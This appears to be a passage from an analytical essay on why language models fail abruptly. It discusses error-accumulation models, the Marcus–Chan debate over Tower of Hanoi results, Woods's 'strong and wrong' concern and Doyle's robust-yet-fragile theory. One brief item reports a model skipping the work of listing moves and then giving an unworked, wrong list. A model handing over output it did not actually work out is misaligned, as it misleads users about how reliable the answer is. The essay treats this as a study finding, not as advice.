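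Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, propose a mechanism that would produce this pattern. They studied long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or adding large numbers. They suppose that a model's attention is always slightly off, that these small errors accumulate as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for average accuracy:

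a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a rate of noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral early. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, it gives these results:

| Length of task | Average accuracy |
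|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

The curve has no jumps, although each answer is either right or wrong. It also starts with a long flat stretch, so a tester who stopped at length 50 would report 98 per cent accuracy and see little sign that doubling the length would cut accuracy by more than a third.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts across Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. They varied task length rather than wording, so their results support the threshold idea but don't show that trivial edits work the same way.

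The example of the 100 tasks shows that abrupt individual failures are compatible with a gentle average decline, so they don't refute the weak claim. It also supports critics, because a gentle average decline is no evidence that any one person's task will decline gently. An insurer with 100,000 houses has fairly predictable fire losses, even though each householder either has a fire or doesn't. Someone who uses a model to sort thousands of survey comments is in the insurer's position and can reasonably rely on the average. A patient asking about one symptom is in the householder's position. If the question has one right answer, the best the patient can hope for when the model fails is a warning, and models don't reliably give warnings.

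### Mitchell, Marcus and a defender

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in The Yale Review in June 2026 that today's systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". Mitchell uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for this mixture of excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. Mitchell's complaint is mainly that it is hard to predict where the failures will occur. A person who is good at one thing is usually good at closely related things, so we can guess where that person will struggle, but such guesses are often wrong for models. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

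According to Mitchell, these failures "have not gone away" as the systems have progressed. That is true, but they may still have become rarer. The essay's example of irrelevant text is the kiwi problem, from a 2024 study whose distractors were not all clearly irrelevant. The essay gives no figures on rewording for newer models.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offers an explanation based on a claim he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He cites a 2025 study by Apple researchers that included the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80 per cent of the time and could hardly solve the eight-disc version. Giving a model the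 algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help.

That drop is steep partly because difficulty is counted in discs instead of moves. Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take 255. If a model gets 80 per cent of the seven-disc puzzles right and its errors on each move are independent, it should get 64 per cent right with eight discs and 17 per cent with ten. Raju and Netrapalli's formula, with q equal to 2, predicts 33 per cent with eight. Claude apparently did worse than both eight-disc predictions, so accumulated errors may not fully explain the drop.

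In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to Marcus, Lawrence Chan reran the puzzle and found a more mundane cause. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing every move would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. A model that can write a program to solve the puzzle has not obviously failed to understand it. Marcus accepts that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that we invented computers to do such tedious work reliably.

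Chan regards the study as the latest in 60 years of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits. Many earlier failures disappeared as models grew and researchers worked on them. In 2019, for example, GPT-2 could barely string sentences together. Chan also gives examples of what would count as evidence for a real limit, including models continuing to be easily distracted by irrelevant details.

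So far, the evidence mostly favors Chan on this point, at least for short distractors. Claude Opus 4.6 lost no more than 2 points on the filtered arithmetic problems. Sensitivity to rewording also seems to be shrinking, though it hasn't disappeared. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the four newest models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, on average, than the older ones.

Training can speed this up. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are typically more robust to paraphrase, and that training small models on paraphrased questions made them about as consistent as far larger ones. *PSF-Med* adjusted 0.1 per cent of the parameters of a small medical model, which then beat a model seven times its size on accuracy and consistency. If this sensitivity were a fundamental limit, it should not be so easy to reduce. Both results concern paraphrases, though, and may not extend to other edits.

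Marcus's explanation also fits some trivial changes better than others. Letters inside circles are rare in training text, and they greatly reduce most small models' performance. But misspelled words and casual phrasing are common on the web, so being outside the training range can't be the only reason a model does worse on them.

### Strong and wrong

Woods is more concerned with how much authority systems have when they fail than with how often they fail. In the December 2025 slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods uses the phrase "Strong and Wrong" and warns that "more capabilities mean larger consequences when software agents misbehave". The danger is a literal-minded machine, which acts sensibly according to its picture of the world but cannot tell that the picture is false. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) adds that such a machine may give no sign of what it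 is doing.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 illustrate this. In each, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a flight-control program repeatedly pushed it down against the pilots' efforts. The crashes killed 346 people. The program's response would have been appropriate if the sensor reading had been correct.

Unlike a harmless paraphrase, a false sensor reading changes what the input means. The crashes therefore can't show that language models are brittle, but Woods's point about authority applies to any kind of failure.

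Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 emails it drafts, and a person reviews them all. Its successor makes a serious error in only 1 of every 1,000 tasks, but it sends payments without review, and each error costs 50 times as much. The expected loss per task is now five times as high, even though errors are ten times rarer. Chan's claim that the failures are shrinking and Woods's claim that the danger is growing can therefore both be true.

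### Do sharp edges move or disappear?

Even if general models sometimes fail abruptly, the total amount of brittleness hasn't necessarily stayed the same. Concluding that it has would require a law of conservation. Woods suggests one in slides that describe messiness as "conserved" when people try to improve systems and draw on a body of theory known as "robust yet fragile".

Much of this theory comes from John Doyle, a control engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and his collaborators. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe systems that design or evolution has tuned for high performance. Such systems withstand the disturbances they were designed for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

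Suppose a forester has a row of 100 trees and can cut only four firebreaks. A spark burns every tree up to the nearest break on each side, or to the end of the row if there is none. Evenly spaced breaks create five groups of 20, so every fire destroys 20 trees. But the forester knows that 99 per cent of sparks land among the first 20 trees, and therefore puts the breaks after trees 5, 10, 15 and 20, which leaves the other 80 trees in one group.

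| Layout | Average loss with the usual sparks | Average loss if sparks land evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Four breaks, evenly spaced | 20 trees | 20 trees |
| Four breaks, placed for the usual sparks | 5.75 trees | 65 trees |
| Eight breaks, four of them among the last 80 trees | 5.11 trees | 13.8 trees |

The tuned layout does much better in the expected conditions and much worse when they change. Doyle and Csete (2011) give a real example in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*. Engineers designed the internet's basic protocols to survive physical attacks on the hardware of a small network whose users trusted one another. Today the hardware is more reliable than the software, and the users are the least trustworthy part, so the same design causes security problems. Doyle and Csete also note that a controller with the best average performance against one kind of noise can be arbitrarily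 fragile to other uncertainties. They treat human perceptual illusions as an unavoidable side effect of how the brain works.

*Complexity and robustness* (2002) claims that robustness and fragility of this sort are inevitably intertwined. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, add that the complexity people introduce to make a system robust can create new weaknesses. But total fragility need not stay constant. In the last row of the forester's table, the forester has twice as many firebreaks and does better than with the evenly spaced layout in both kinds of weather. The trade-off holds only while the budget is fixed, and developers have greatly increased the data and computation behind general models.

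The strictest form of conservation is a theorem about feedback, which is what a thermostat or an autopilot uses to correct its own errors. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. For a large class of stable systems,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies. A factor below 1 makes the logarithm negative, so any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere.

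If feedback halves disturbances across 10 units of frequency, it contributes 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.9, to the integral. The system could offset this by doubling disturbances across another 10 units, or by amplifying them by just 10 per cent across about 73 units. So even when the total is fixed, the system can have a mild weakness over a wide range instead of a severe one over a narrow range. The theorem also depends on details of feedback that have no obvious counterpart in a prompt. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) ties it to the difference in a system's speed with and without feedback. Nobody has derived an equivalent for the wording of questions.

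### Evidence of a trade-off in language models

In a few results, further training or a new ability seems to have changed which trivial changes affect a model. Training Llama 2 as a chatbot mostly made it less sensitive to the wording of survey questions but more sensitive to typos. A label on an apple misled CLIP because the model could read.

Making models ignore trivial changes might also make them ignore important ones. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models programming problems with altered instructions and ran the resulting code on the original tests. Even with 90 per cent of the prompt missing, the code passed in 85 per cent of cases, presumably because the models recognized familiar problems and supplied the usual solutions. That helps a user who forgot to mention something but is dangerous for one who wants something slightly unusual. Ismailov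 and Asanova conclude that models often ignore both noise and real changes of meaning. They did not show a trade-off between overreacting to trivial changes and missing important ones.

Other results point the opposite way. Howe and colleagues' adversarial training usually preserved or improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the adjusted model in *PSF-Med* became more accurate and more consistent. *Robustness in Large Language Models* says that progress on one kind of robustness can strengthen or undermine the others, which is compatible with all of these findings.

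In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeat the argument that training on word prediction suits models to common text and tasks. This argument is the closest counterpart to Doyle's tuned systems, but their experiments did not show that getting better at common tasks had made the models worse at rare ones.

Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, describes another way that protection can lead to weakness. When a biological system corrects the errors of its parts, the parts face less pressure to be reliable and may deteriorate. Frank relates this idea to the dense connections in neural networks, but only as a conceptual parallel.

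For language models, the claim that edges only move rests on an analogy and a few suggestive examples. Biologists have tested their version further. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) used random sampling to measure sensitivity in three mathematical models of cell division, and found that fragile mechanisms were targets of drugs in cancer trials.

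A comparable test for language models would be to train several copies of one model with increasing protection against typos, then measure how each copy responds to paraphrases, distractors, new formats and real changes of meaning. If the other weaknesses grew as the typo errors shrank, that would be evidence of a trade-off. If they stayed the same or shrank too, someone who believes fragility is conserved could still say that it had moved to some kind of edit that nobody had tested. To be testable, the claim has to predict where the new weakness will appear.
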